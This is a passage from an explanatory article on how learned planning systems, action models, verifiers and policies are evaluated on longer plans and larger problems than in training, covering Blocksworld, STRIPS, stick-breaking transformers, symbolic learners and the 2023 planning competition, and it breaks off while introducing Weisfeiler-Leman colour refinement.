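# Testing learned planning and action models on longer plans and more objects than in training

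## Planning problems, learned action models and what makes a test problem larger

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program finds a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a goal. A planning program needs an action model, which describes when each action applies and what it changes. Engineers traditionally write this model by hand. Researchers also train action models from examples, and some train neural networks that choose actions without a written model.

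The training examples mostly come from small problems, because someone has to solve a problem before a network can learn from the solution. Gupta, Pallagani and colleagues (2026), in *On Sample-Efficient Generalized Planning via Learned Transition Models*, generated theirs with a classical planner (a program that searches for a plan using a written action model) and deliberately kept the training problems small. Problems in real use tend to be larger, so researchers test learned systems on problems bigger than any in training. What a good score shows depends on how the test problems were larger and what counted as success.

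### Blocksworld, written out in full

The standard example is Blocksworld, which Asai (2018), in *Photo-Realistic Blocksworld Dataset*, traces back to a language-understanding program of 1971. Blocks stand in stacks on a table, and a single hand moves them one at a time. Five predicates describe any situation: on(x, y) means that block x rests directly on block y; ontable(x) and holding(x) explain themselves; handempty means that the hand is free. The remaining predicate, clear(x), holds when nothing sits on x and, as the plain-English rules in *PlanBench* (2022) add, x is not in the hand. Four actions change the situation:

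| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up(x) | clear(x), ontable(x), handempty | holding(x) | ontable(x), clear(x), handempty |
| put-down(x) | holding(x) | clear(x), handempty, ontable(x) | holding(x) |
| stack(x, y) | holding(x), clear(y) | clear(x), handempty, on(x, y) | holding(x), clear(y) |
| unstack(x, y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty | holding(x), clear(y) | clear(x), handempty, on(x, y) |

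This format of preconditions, added facts and deleted facts is called STRIPS, and it is the standard formalism of the field. People usually write such descriptions in a language called PDDL.

A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment, and any fact missing from the set is false. For example, if block A is alone on the table and block B is on block C, which is on the table, the state is {ontable(A), clear(A), on(B, C), clear(B), ontable(C), handempty}. All three preconditions of pick-up(A) are in the set, so the action is applicable. It deletes ontable(A), clear(A) and handempty and adds holding(A), which leaves {holding(A), on(B, C), clear(B), ontable(C)}. The action stack(A, B) is now applicable. It deletes holding(A) and clear(B) and adds clear(A), handempty and on(A, B). The resulting state, {on(A, B), clear(A), handempty, on(B, C), ontable(C)}, is a tower of three blocks. The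 facts about C remain because neither action deletes them.

The state that an action produces is its successor. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *AI Planning*, define it for an applicable action a in state s as

s′ = (s ∖ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

that is, delete first, then add. Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, write the same operation with the deletions last. The order matters only when an action adds and deletes the same fact. Chen and colleagues use an action that moves a dog from one room to another; if both rooms happen to be the bedroom, the dog stays put under their definition and vanishes from the state under the other. No applicable Blocksworld action has this problem, but two programs that follow different conventions could disagree about other domains.

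A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if each action is applicable in the state reached by the actions before it and the final state contains the goal. For the goal on(A, B), the plan pick-up(A), stack(A, B) is valid. A plan that starts with stack(A, B) is invalid because the hand is empty. The plan pick-up(A), put-down(A) is also invalid. Both actions are applicable, but they return to the initial state, where A is not on B.

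The predicates and the four actions make up the domain, which stays fixed. An instance adds a set of objects, an initial state and a goal. Some sets of facts can't be initial states. For example, on(A, B) and on(B, A) can't both be true. Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, point out that domains normally have implicit constraints that the initial state must satisfy and every action preserves. PDDL files rarely state these constraints, so any claim about "all instances" of Blocksworld depends on which constraints are assumed.

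The table above is a lifted description because x and y are variables that stand for any block. A grounded description uses named blocks instead, with separate entries for stack(A, B), stack(A, C), and so on. Núñez-Molina and colleagues extracted a grounded stack action for A and B from one of their networks, which was trained on action sequences over eight blocks. The action's preconditions and effects match those in the table. The researchers then replaced A and B with variables to get the lifted rule.

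### How quickly the problems grow

With n blocks, pick-up and put-down each have n grounded versions. Stack and unstack each take an ordered pair of different blocks, so each has n(n − 1). The total is 2n + 2n(n − 1) = 2n² grounded actions, or 128 for eight blocks.

The number of states grows far faster. To count the arrangements with an empty hand, line up all n blocks (n! ways) and cut the line into k stacks at k − 1 of the n − 1 gaps. Dividing by k! removes the order of the stacks, which has no meaning on the table. Summing over the possible numbers of stacks gives

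Σₖ (n!/k!) · C(n − 1, k − 1), for k from 1 to n.

Three blocks have 6 + 6 + 1 = 13 possible arrangements, four have 73, and seven have 37,633. Seventeen blocks, the most used in the Blocksworld tests of Gupta and colleagues, have about 27 quadrillion. Memorising every seven-block arrangement would therefore help a system very little with seventeen blocks.

Finding some plan is still easy. As Asai describes, a planner can put every block on the table and then build the desired stacks from the bottom up. If the hand starts empty, taking the stacks apart and building the new ones each take at most 2(n − 1) actions for n blocks, so 4(n − 1) actions always suffice. That is 28 actions for eight blocks and 64 for seventeen. Finding the shortest plan is hard, because deciding whether a plan within a given length exists is NP-hard. Large Blocksworld instances are therefore a fair test of whether a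 system has learned a general procedure, as long as the test accepts any valid plan.

### Four kinds of learned system

Researchers use "planner" and "world model" loosely, so results for quite different systems are presented together. Identifying each system's inputs and outputs helps distinguish them.

An **explicit action model** is a learned version of the table above. It is correct if it agrees with the true model in every reachable state about which actions apply and what they produce, even if the wording differs. For example, one architecture that Núñez-Molina and colleagues tested learned a stack action that refers to facts called p80 and p99. They could not recover the original names of these facts, but such a model can still predict perfectly. A missing precondition lets a planner return plans that fail in the world, and an unnecessary one rules out plans that would have worked.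 Núñez-Molina and colleagues measured whether their networks correctly label every action in a sequence as applicable or inapplicable, and separately whether a classical planner can solve problems with the extracted model. Planning success is weaker evidence that the whole model is correct, because it doesn't reveal errors in actions the planner never uses.

A **neural transition model** predicts the next state directly and has no list of rules to inspect. It usually takes a state and an action as input, and its prediction is correct if it equals the true next state. *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026) uses a looser criterion, a retrieval score that counts a hit when the right answer is among the top five of 128 candidates, which would happen 3.9% of the time by chance. One-step scores also overstate how well these models predict long plans, because errors accumulate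 over many steps.

Unusually, the transition model of Gupta and colleagues takes the current state and the goal as input, but no action, and estimates the state a good plan would reach next. Their program then uses the hand-written action model to list all the true successors of the current state and moves to the one nearest the estimate, so every step is guaranteed to be valid. The success rate therefore measures how well the network steers towards the goal, but gives very little evidence about whether it has learned when actions apply.

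A **plan verifier** takes an initial state, a plan and a goal, and classifies the plan as valid or invalid. It is correct if it does this correctly for every such triple. Sarrof and colleagues trained transformers (the neural architecture behind large language models) on this task, with equal numbers of valid and invalid plans, so that guessing scores 50%. Some of the invalid plans missed the goal, and others contained an action whose preconditions failed. That action was always the last one in the plan, so a model could score well on these data and still be poor at detecting a violation in the middle of a plan, where a faulty planner might well produce one.

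A **policy** picks the next action from the current state and goal, while some learned planners, such as the one in *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning* (2025), write out a whole plan at once. Either is correct if it produces a valid plan for each instance, which does not require explicit knowledge of what actions do. A policy or program meant for a whole domain is a generalised plan, but definitions of its scope differ. *GenePlan* (2026) defines it as a function that gives a valid plan for every instance in a finite set. Chen and colleagues describe the aim of generalised planning as compact solutions to infinite sets of problems, and Asai's put-everything-down procedure is a generalised plan in this stronger sense. Running every instance can establish correctness only under the finite definition.

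The usual measure for policies and planners is coverage, the share of test instances that a system solves. Gupta and colleagues count an instance as solved if the plan reaches the goal within a step limit and passes VAL, a plan validator that executes the plan on the true action model. Their limit is 100 steps or ten times the number of objects, whichever is greater. This is generous, since it allows 170 steps for seventeen blocks, where 64 are enough.

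Low coverage can result from running out of time rather than from producing wrong plans. In the same experiments, the classical planner Fast Downward, which has the exact action model, solved all validation instances of Logistics (a package-delivery domain) but only 26% of the largest instances, because each run stopped after 60 seconds. It was searching for optimal plans, which takes much more work than finding any plan. Reports of coverage should therefore state the time and step limits, and preferably count wrong plans separately from missing ones.

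### Longer plans and more objects

A test can use longer action sequences than training while keeping the same objects. In the larger Blocksworld setting of Núñez-Molina and colleagues, training and testing use the same eight blocks, but sequences have up to 50 domain actions in training and up to 200 in the test. The test introduces no new facts or actions, so the network only has to track the state for longer.

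A test can also add objects. New objects bring facts and actions that never occurred in training, and they increase the number of distinct symbols in a transformer's input. Sarrof and colleagues reduced this problem by drawing object names at random from a pool large enough for the biggest test instance. All the names could then appear in training, though never as many at once as in the largest tests. In domains other than Blocksworld, the added objects can be things such as rooms. *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents* (2026) reports on a robot policy trained on floorplans of three to six rooms and tested on eight, twelve and eighteen. The policy had a 36% success rate with eighteen rooms.

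In most benchmarks, plan length and object count rise together, largely because of the domains themselves. In Blocksworld, problems with more blocks need more moves. No eight-block problem needs more than 28 actions, so a 200-action sequence over eight blocks must include many unnecessary ones. The sequences used by Núñez-Molina and colleagues, for example, are random walks. Such sequences are a reasonable test for an action model or a verifier, which should handle any sequence. They are less useful for testing policies, because a Blocksworld policy needs a long plan only when there are many blocks.

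If coverage drops on larger instances, the model may be losing track of the state, struggling with unfamiliar objects, or both. Sarrof and colleagues tried to separate these causes. Their training plans have 11 to 100 actions, and the number of objects rises with plan length. In a follow-up, they held the plan at 100 actions and added objects, then held the objects fixed and lengthened the plan. The informative results come from Colors, a domain about putting coloured balls into bags. One version permits redundant actions, such as adding a colour already in the bag. In that version, the verifier's accuracy on 100-action plans fell from 80% with 13 objects to 67% with 15. With 15 objects, accuracy was 67% for plans of 141 to 160 actions and 64% for plans of 181 to 200. In a version that forbids redundant actions (a well-formed domain, where every listed effect changes the state), accuracy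 stayed above 99% both when objects were added and when plans were lengthened.

In these results, the extra objects hurt performance more than the extra length. But the two effects aren't fully separated. Under their data-generation recipe, a 100-action training plan in Colors has about ten objects, so the runs with 15 objects were outside the training range even before the plans got longer. A test of length alone would keep the number of objects at a value seen in training.

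### Training, interpolation and extrapolation

Gupta and colleagues reused the data splits from *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning*. Each cell below gives the number of instances and their size.

| Split | Blocksworld | Gripper | Logistics | VisitAll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 9 with 4, 6 or 7 blocks | 4 with 2, 4, 6 or 8 balls | 12 with 1, 3 or 5 goals | 207 with 1 to 16 cells |
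| Validation | 3 with 8 blocks | 2 with 9 or 10 balls | 4 with 6 goals | 24 with 18 or 20 cells |
| Interpolation | 3 with 5 blocks | 3 with 3, 5 or 7 balls | 9 with 2 or 4 goals | 37 with 2 to 15 cells |
| Extrapolation | 20 with 9 to 17 blocks | 16 with 12 to 42 balls | 18 with 7 to 15 goals | 219 with 24 to 121 cells |

Interpolation means unseen instances within the range of training sizes, such as five blocks after training on four, six and seven. Extrapolation means instances larger than any in training. The validation set is used to choose among saved versions of the network. Its instances are slightly larger than the training ones, so this choice already favours versions that can handle somewhat larger problems. For Blocksworld, nine blocks is the first larger size that had no influence on the final system. The sets are also small, and with three interpolation instances, one failure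 lowers coverage by 33 percentage points.

Other papers divide training and test problems differently. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) uses Blocksworld instances of 3 to 12 blocks, with plans of up to about 40 actions, and holds out 30% of them while preserving the distribution of plan lengths. This tests interpolation, although some of the problems are harder than many in other papers' extrapolation sets, so a perfect score would not show whether a model can handle 13 blocks. *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* uses "extrapolation" for new instances, whether or not they are larger than those in training, as opposed to new plans for instances already seen. Its models were moderately reliable on new plans for known instances, but their reliability collapsed on new instances.

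All these splits reflect the hope that learned systems are compositional, meaning that they handle known parts in new and larger combinations. In Blocksworld the parts are the predicates and the four actions. A correct lifted action model is compositional by construction, since its rule for stack doesn't depend on the number of blocks. A grounded model recombines its parts only among the objects it lists. Núñez-Molina and colleagues report generalisation to exponentially many unseen initial states and goals. These are new combinations, but they all involve the same eight blocks. The grounded model can't represent a ninth block until someone replaces the block names with variables.

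How well a neural network handles larger problems depends heavily on how the state is encoded. Gupta and colleagues compared two encodings. One gives each object its own slot in a fixed-length vector and fills unused slots with a padding value, so if the training problems have at most seven blocks, every slot after the seventh contains only padding during training. The other treats the state and goal as a graph and counts small local patterns in it, which yields a vector of the same length for seven blocks or a hundred. This encoding can represent larger instances, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will handle them correctly. The list of patterns comes from the training instances, so a pattern that first appears at twelve blocks has no entry in the vector.

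## Comparing a learned action model with the true one on longer action sequences

When researchers write the true action model themselves, they can generate as many action sequences as they like and label every action as applicable or inapplicable. They can then count a learned model's errors exactly and lengthen the test sequences without changing anything else.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues argued that predicting legal next steps is a weak test, because a sequence model can do it very well and still confuse different states. They proposed two other tests. The first is whether the model allows the same continuations after any two sequences that lead to the same state. In Blocksworld, for example, pick-up(A) followed by put-down(A) returns to the starting state, so the model should allow the same actions afterwards as it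 did before. The second is whether the model can distinguish two sequences that lead to different states by recognising the continuations that work after only one of them. The researchers applied these tests to transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. The transformers nearly always gave legal directions, but they did poorly on the tests, and their routes often failed when the researchers forced detours.

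Núñez-Molina and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the state representations inside transformers are not good enough for planning. They then tried to train networks that support planning, in domains where they could check every answer.

### Labelling actions without seeing the states

Their networks read a sequence of actions and label each one as applicable or inapplicable. The actions are opaque symbols, so the input doesn't show that stack(A, B) and pick-up(A) involve the same block. An action is applicable if, for each of its preconditions, the last earlier action that affected the precondition made it true. A network that can label any action can also list the possible next actions by labelling every candidate in turn, so the researchers treat the task as a form of next-token prediction, which language models are trained to do.

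The training sequences reveal the initial and final states through artificial actions, but not the intermediate states. Each sequence starts with an action that makes every fact false, followed by one action for each fact that is true at the start. It ends with test actions. For example, test-clear(B) has the precondition clear(B) and changes nothing, so its label shows whether clear(B) holds at the end. In another version of the experiment, a single artificial action stands for a whole initial state from a fixed list of 50 or 100.

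The training set has 100,000 sequences, in which each domain action is equally likely to be applicable or inapplicable. Half of the 200,000 longer test sequences contain only applicable actions, and the other half end with a single inapplicable one. A sequence counts as correct only if the network labels every action in it correctly, including the artificial ones. This criterion is strict because eight blocks alone give about 80 facts to test.

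### One attention head per fact

Each attention head in a transformer computes, at each position in a sequence, a weighted combination of information from other positions, here only earlier ones. The STRIPS Transformer, the more specialised of the study's two designs, has one head for each fact. For every pair of a fact and an action, it stores three numbers between 0 and 1, which represent whether the fact is a precondition of the action, whether the action affects the fact, and whether the action deletes the fact.

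The score S(i, j) is the product of two of these numbers: the precondition number of action i and the effect number of action j. It is 1 if action i needs the fact and the earlier action j affects it. Several earlier actions may have affected the fact, but only the latest determines whether it is true now. Stick-breaking attention picks out that action with the weight

w(i, j) = S(i, j) · ∏ₖ (1 − S(i, k)), for k from j + 1 to i − 1.

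The name comes from breaking pieces off a stick. Each action, from the most recent to the oldest, gets a fraction of the remaining stick equal to its score. An action with a score of 1 gets everything that is left, so older actions get nothing.

Suppose the hand holds A, while B is clear and on the table. The sequence is stack(A, B), unstack(A, B), put-down(A), pick-up(B). The head for clear(B) checks the fourth action as follows.

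| Step j | Action | Score S(4, j) | Weight w(4, j) | Deletes clear(B)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stack(A, B) | 1 | 1 · (1 − 1) · (1 − 0) = 0 | 1 |
| 2 | unstack(A, B) | 1 | 1 · (1 − 0) = 1 | 0 |
| 3 | put-down(A) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The head multiplies each weight by the number in the last column and adds the results. The sum is 0, which means that the precondition clear(B) holds and doesn't rule out pick-up(B). If pick-up(B) came straight after stack(A, B), all the weight would fall on stack and the output would be 1, because A would still be on top of B. The network then combines the heads so that an action is inapplicable if any of its preconditions fails.

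Núñez-Molina and colleagues prove that this network labels sequences of any length correctly if its numbers match the true model. Training only brings the numbers close to 0 or 1, and the small errors compound over long gaps. If 150 irrelevant actions each had a score of 0.01, only 0.99¹⁵⁰, or 22%, of the stick would be left for the action that set the fact. The researchers round the trained numbers to 0 or 1 before testing, which prevents this loss.

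Their other design, the stick-breaking transformer, is much closer to a standard transformer. It has no heads reserved for particular facts and no explicit preconditions or effects. It differs from a standard transformer in using stick-breaking attention instead of softmax, the usual way to turn scores into weights. Softmax ignores order, so it would give stack and unstack in the table the same weight. Standard transformers therefore need positional encodings, which give each symbol's position, but the stick-breaking transformer has none.

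### Accuracy beyond the training length

The table gives the share of test sequences with every label correct, averaged over three training runs, for the larger setting of each domain. One standard transformer uses sinusoidal encodings, which mark absolute positions, and the other uses rotary encodings, which represent relative distances. In Ferry, a boat carries cars between ports.

| Domain | Longest training and test sequences | Stick-breaking | Sinusoidal | Rotary |
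|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 8 blocks | 50 and 200 | 99.8% | 23.7% | 36.3% |
| Ferry, 8 cars, 7 ports | 50 and 200 | 99.9% | 25.8% | 53.0% |
| Sliding-tile puzzle, 8 tiles | 50 and 200 | 99.7% | 25.3% | 40.2% |
| Maze, 7 × 7 cells | 200 and 400 | 95.8% | 51.0% | 57.8% |
| Logistics, 5 cities, 4 packages | 50 and 200 | 98.7% | 28.1% | 41.2% |

All three networks labelled at least 99.4% of the training sequences correctly, so training accuracy gave no warning of the differences.

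The number of domain actions in each test sequence is uniformly random between zero and the maximum, so about a quarter of the test sequences (half in Maze) are no longer than the training ones. A network that succeeded on all of these and failed on every longer sequence would score about 25%, or 50% in Maze. The sinusoidal transformer's scores are very close to this, which suggests that it fails almost as soon as sequences exceed the training length. The rotary transformer handles somewhat longer sequences.

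The same calculation makes the stick-breaking transformer's result in Maze slightly less impressive. If all its errors fell on sequences longer than those in training, its accuracy on those sequences would be about 92% in Maze and still above 99.7% in Blocksworld. The experiment also doesn't show whether the different attention or the lack of positional encodings was responsible for the results, because the stick-breaking transformer differs from the standard ones in both.

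The STRIPS Transformer did worse, although its structure matches the problem exactly. With eight blocks and initial states given fact by fact, it labelled 54% of training sequences and 29% of test sequences correctly on average. Its best run reached 98% and 65%. The researchers suspect that gradient descent, the standard training method, has more trouble finding good parameters for this design, even though suitable parameters have been proven to exist.

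### Extracting rules from the networks

The researchers extract an action model from the STRIPS Transformer by rounding its numbers and reading off the preconditions and effects. The other networks have no such numbers, so the researchers first reconstruct the hidden states. After each action in a sequence, they append every test action in turn and record which ones the network labels applicable. They count a fact as a precondition of an action if it was true before at least 95% of that action's uses, and as added or deleted if that was the most common change.

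They then give the extracted model to a classical planner and check its plans against the true model. When they extracted the rules from the short training sequences, all three networks yielded models that solved every problem in four domains and 98% in Maze. The results from the longer test sequences were very different:

| Domain | Stick-breaking | Sinusoidal | Rotary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 100% | 0% | 0% |
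| Ferry | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Sliding-tile puzzle | 100% | 1% | 2% |
| Maze | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| Logistics | 100% | 0% | 32% |

Standard transformers that fail on long sequences still contain enough information to extract an action model that works on those sequences. Within the training length, they track the facts well enough to reveal what each action does. The extraction method derives each action's rule by a vote over many uses of the action, which removes occasional errors. The rule doesn't depend on position in the sequence, so a planner can apply it at step 150 exactly as at step 1. On long sequences, the reconstructed states are mostly wrong, and so are the rules extracted from them.

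With voting, the stick-breaking transformer for eight blocks yielded a model with perfect planning accuracy after only 1,000 training sequences, although the transformer itself needed 5,000 to label more than 90% of the test sequences correctly. But the extraction results for this network don't quite show learning from action sequences alone, because the researchers must know the complete list of facts to provide a test action for each one. These test actions also help the network learn. When the initial states came from a list of 100, test accuracy was 87% without them and 98.5% with them.

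High labelling accuracy doesn't guarantee good planning either. In one Maze experiment with 50 initial states, the stick-breaking transformer scored 100% on the longer test sequences, to the reported precision, but its extracted model solved only 64% of the planning problems. With 100 initial states, this rose to 99%. Planning was probably worse with fewer initial states because some facts happened to be true almost every time an action was used, so the 95% rule turned them into unnecessary preconditions.

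### Symbolic learners

Symbolic algorithms can also learn from action sequences, and they produce lifted models directly. They use the arguments of each action, which show that stack(A, B) and pick-up(A) share a block. LOCM (Cresswell, McCluskey and West, 2013) infers how each action changes an object's condition from consecutive actions that involve that object. *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2024) describes LOCM as fast but heuristic, with no clear account of the domains it can learn.

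They give a small counterexample. Action a makes a fact r true. Action b uses up r and makes p₁ true, while action c uses up r and makes p₂ true. Action d needs both p₁ and p₂ and deletes them. LOCM discovers only one of these two facts, because one is enough to explain why d can't occur twice in a row. If that fact is p₁, the learned model wrongly accepts the sequence a, b, d.

Their algorithm, SIFT, tests every candidate fact that the actions' arguments allow. It assumes a well-formed domain, so two successive actions that affect the same fact must have opposite effects: if one adds it, the next must delete it. Consider the sequence pick(o, c), move(c, c′), drop(o, c′), pick(o, c′), in which an agent carries an object between cells. A fact about o that only pick and drop affect is possible, because those two actions alternate. A fact about o that only pick affects is impossible, because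 the two picks would then be successive, so pick would have to both add and delete it. SIFT turns the surviving candidates into facts with effects, then gives each action the preconditions that held every time the action was used.

For any well-formed domain, some finite set of sequences is enough for SIFT to learn a model equivalent to the true one, provided that the data also show when different sequences reach the same state. The theorem doesn't show whether a given set is sufficient, and Gösgens and colleagues note that this may be undecidable in general. They therefore checked the learned models on larger instances, for example going from seven blocks to eight and from the 8-puzzle to the 15-puzzle. Five plain action sequences, mostly of a few dozen to a few hundred actions each, were enough for a 100% success rate in 12 of 14 domains. In Blocksworld with the usual four actions, they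 used sequences of 85 actions.

The exceptions were Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, with 4%, and Grid, with 0%, even though these sequences had 10,000 actions. In Sokoban, random actions soon push boxes into positions from which they can't be moved, so the rest of the sequence reveals little. Adding a pull action fixed this. In Grid, cells can't be locked again after they are opened, so a sequence shows each lock opening only once and from one side. No number of plain sequences can reveal that opening it from another side leads to the same state. When the data included this information, SIFT learned both domains correctly. Longer sequences therefore don't necessarily provide better evidence for training or testing.

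SIFT also needs more informative action names than an observer would naturally have. To record unstack(x, y), someone must already know that the block underneath matters. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2026) extends the algorithm to sequences that omit such arguments. In Blocksworld, the new version, SIFT+, first learns that the hand holds at most one block, and can then infer which block drop() refers to. On average, its input contained 55% of the original arguments, along with information about which states are the same. The learned models correctly classified every test sequence as valid or invalid. Half of the sequences were valid, and all came from instances not used in training.

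These algorithms need far less data than the 100,000 sequences in the neural experiments, but the results aren't directly comparable. SIFT's running time grows exponentially with the number of action types, and with opaque symbols, each of the 128 grounded actions for eight blocks is a separate type. Basic SIFT also assumes error-free data, since a single misrecorded action can eliminate a true fact.

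### How errors compound

If each step is correct with probability p, independently of the others, n steps are all correct with probability pⁿ. With 99% accuracy per step, a 100-step prediction is entirely correct 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a 200-step prediction 13% of the time. With 99.9% accuracy, the figures are 90% and 82%. A 200-step prediction needs 99.65% accuracy per step to be entirely correct half the time.

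By this standard, the stick-breaking transformer is extremely accurate. Its test sequences in Blocksworld have 100 domain actions on average, and 0.2% of the sequences contain an error. If the errors are independent, that is about one error per 50,000 domain actions.

However, the formula is easy to misuse because it relies on a strong assumption that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate. The sinusoidal transformer, for example, made an error in 0.6% of its Blocksworld training sequences, which have 25 domain actions on average. At the same error rate per action, it would have scored about 98% on the test sequences, but it scored 24%. Its error rate rose sharply beyond the training length, which no calculation from the training results could have revealed.

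Errors can also cluster in certain problems, which makes the formula too pessimistic. Suppose a model is always right in half of all problems and 98% accurate per step in the others. Its average accuracy per step is 99%, but it gets 57% of 100-step predictions right, not the 37% given by the formula. An incorrect rule for one action has a similar effect, since it ruins every plan that depends on the rule but no others.

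When a model predicts each state from its own previous prediction, one mistake can cause others, though a later action may also correct the mistake. For example, if a model wrongly deletes clear(B), a later unstack(A, B) will add it again. In the networks that label actions, one wrong label doesn't cause others, because these networks always take the actual action sequence as input and never their own earlier labels. Their scores fall with length partly because a longer sequence has more labels to get right.

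A planner doesn't choose actions at random, so if a model wrongly allows an action that looks like a shortcut, the planner is likely to use it. In Blocksworld with 100 initial states, the STRIPS Transformer labelled 99.6% of the test sequences correctly, but 9% of the plans from its extracted models contained an inapplicable action. Error rates can therefore be much higher in plans than on random sequences.

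*STRIPS-WM* (Ajith and Chamzas, 2026) reports a related problem with a model learned from images of a simulated table-setting task. The model reproduced every observed transition exactly, but its plans failed more often as the tasks required more steps. The data recorded only successful actions, so the researchers had to treat most actions not tried in a given state as inapplicable there. Some of the failures probably came from untried actions that the model still permitted, since a longer plan has more opportunities to include one.

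New observations can stop errors from accumulating. In a separate simulation with a robot arm, Ajith and Chamzas took a new image after each action, re-estimated the state and replanned if necessary. The robot could recover from a failed grasp if the result was one of the 101 states in its model. It couldn't recover when an object landed between two expected positions, because no combination of the learned facts described that situation.

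### Exact faults in small worlds

An extracted model can be checked much more thoroughly than a neural network. The eight-block model is a list of 128 actions, and if every entry matches the true one, the model is correct for sequences of any length over those blocks. If the entries use different facts, a program can compare the two models in every reachable state. There are 394,353 states with an empty hand and 8 × 37,633 with a block in it, which makes 695,417 states and about 89 million state-action pairs, a manageable number to check. A network's labels depend on the whole preceding sequence, so there is no comparable finite list to check. Testing it on even 200,000 sequences only estimates its error rate on sequences of the same kind.

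Evaluators who know the true model can also identify what kind of error occurred. In Logistics with five cities and 50 initial states, the models from the STRIPS Transformer produced inapplicable plans for 26% of problems and no plan for another 20%. Inapplicable plans are more dangerous than missing ones if a system acts without further checks. Safe learning methods aim to rule out inapplicable plans, but they leave more problems unsolved.

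This precision depends on having the true model, which a learned model is meant to replace in most applications. The five domains are also deterministic, with error-free labels and a complete list of facts, and theoretical work has identified other domains where length generalisation fails. Even a perfect score at 200 steps does not show how well a system would handle more objects.

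## Testing learned planners on more objects than they were trained on

Researchers have tested small transformers, graph networks and large language models on problems with more objects than they were trained on. The results range from complete failure to solving more problems than the best classical planners. The difference comes partly from how the systems represent objects and partly from the help many of them get from the true action model.

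### The 2023 planning competition

The International Planning Competition is a recurring contest between planning programs. In the learning track of its 2023 edition, programs studied small problems from a domain and then had to solve larger ones from the same domain. Seipp and Segovia-Aguas (2023), in *IPC 2023*, describe the design. Each of the ten domains had about 99 easy training instances, followed by 30 easy, 30 medium and 30 hard test instances. The hard ones were very large:

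| Domain | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (blocks) | 5–30 | 35–150 | 160–500 |
| Ferry (cars) | 1–20 | 10–100 | 200–1,000 |
| Sokoban (boxes) | 1–4 | 5–35 | 40–80 |
| Transport (packages) | 1–15 | 5–45 | 20–200 |

The organisers generated a plan for every instance with a strategy written for its domain and checked these plans with two validators, so every test problem had a solution. They ran all the programs themselves on a single CPU core, allowing 24 hours of learning per domain and 30 minutes per test problem. For each test problem it solved, a program earned the length of a reference plan divided by the length of its own plan. In total, 900 points were available.

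| Program | What it learns | Score |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | Nothing (a classical planner, for comparison) | 517.6 |
| GOFAI, the winner | Which grounded actions a classical planner should consider | 508.5 |
| HUZAR | To tell good transitions from bad ones | 467.0 |
| Vanir | Hierarchical policies | 342.6 |
| Muninn | A graph network for the domain | 226.3 |
| ASNets | A neural network built from the domain's actions | 29.1 |

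The winner scored slightly less than LAMA, which learns nothing. The programs that relied most on neural networks did worst, although Muninn did better in Blocksworld than it did overall. It scored 40.6 there, and each instance gives at most one point, so it must have solved at least 41 of the 90 instances, including at least 11 with 35 blocks or more. Muninn was at a disadvantage because its developers had optimised it for graphics processors, which the competition didn't provide, so some of its failures may have been timeouts.

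Vanir has scores in only five domains, but in Ferry it beat LAMA by 76.3 to 64.0. Two other programs searched for generalised plans, but neither learned anything usable in the competition's domains.

### Plansformer and PlanGPT

*Plansformer* (Pallagani, Muppasani and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned a language model, pretrained on program code, on planning problems and their optimal plans. After training on Blocksworld problems with two to five blocks, the model produced valid plans for 90% of unseen problems in the same size range.

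In a supplementary experiment, Plansformer was trained only on problems with two or three blocks. Two blocks have 3 arrangements and three blocks have 13, so there are 3 · 2 + 13 · 12 = 162 problems with different start and goal arrangements, and the training set contained all of them. The test set had 50 problems with four blocks and 50 with five. Its plans averaged 10 actions, compared with 4 in training. Plansformer solved 64% of the test problems.

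The version trained on two to five blocks solved 87% of the same test problems. The 23-percentage-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of size, because that version also had 14,400 training problems, 89 times as many. Those training problems may have included some of the test problems, since only 73 · 72 = 5,256 different four-block problems exist.

Gupta and colleagues later ran the released version of Plansformer on larger problems. It solved all three instances with five blocks, a size it had seen in training, and none of the 20 instances with 9 to 17 blocks. This is consistent with the earlier result, since five blocks have only 501 arrangements, few enough that partial memorisation could help solve many problems, while nine blocks have more than four million. Plansformer also scored zero in Gripper, Logistics and VisitAll, but the released version had never been trained on those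 domains, so these scores aren't evidence about the effect of problem size.

PlanGPT, published in 2024, is a transformer trained from scratch on 63,000 problems per domain. Its developers reported 94% coverage in VisitAll, where an agent must visit every cell of a grid. *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning* gives two reasons to doubt that this score reflects a general skill. First, 1,931 of the 6,231 test problems were also in the training set. Second, the cells had names that contained their coordinates, such as loc-x1-y2. When the researchers gave the cells random names, coverage fell from 93.8% to zero, even though the problems still listed which cells were adjacent. In Blocksworld, where the names carry no information, renaming barely changed coverage.

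A model that relies on such names can't be expected to handle a larger grid, because the new cells have names it never learned. PlanGPT also learns a separate vector for each position in its input and output. Larger problems use positions that never occurred in training, so the vectors for those positions are untrained.

The researchers retrained PlanGPT on small problems with random object names and compared it with a new design, the symmetry-aware transformer. In training, this transformer receives two copies of each problem with different object names and is penalised for differences between its internal computations on the two. It also has no positional encodings. But like PlanGPT, it chooses object names from a fixed list, so it can't represent a problem with more objects than the list has names.

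### Counting patterns instead of filling slots

Counting patterns with Weisfeiler-Leman colour refinement, as Gupta and colleagues do, is another way to make a system independent of the names and number of objects.

For example, suppose block A is alone on the table, B is on C, and the goal is on(A, B). The method draws a graph with a node for each block, each true fact and each goal fact, and connects every fact to the blocks it involves. Each node then gets a label, called a colour. All blocks start with the same colour. A fact's colour depends on its predicate and on whether it is an achieved goal, an unachieved goal or not a goal.

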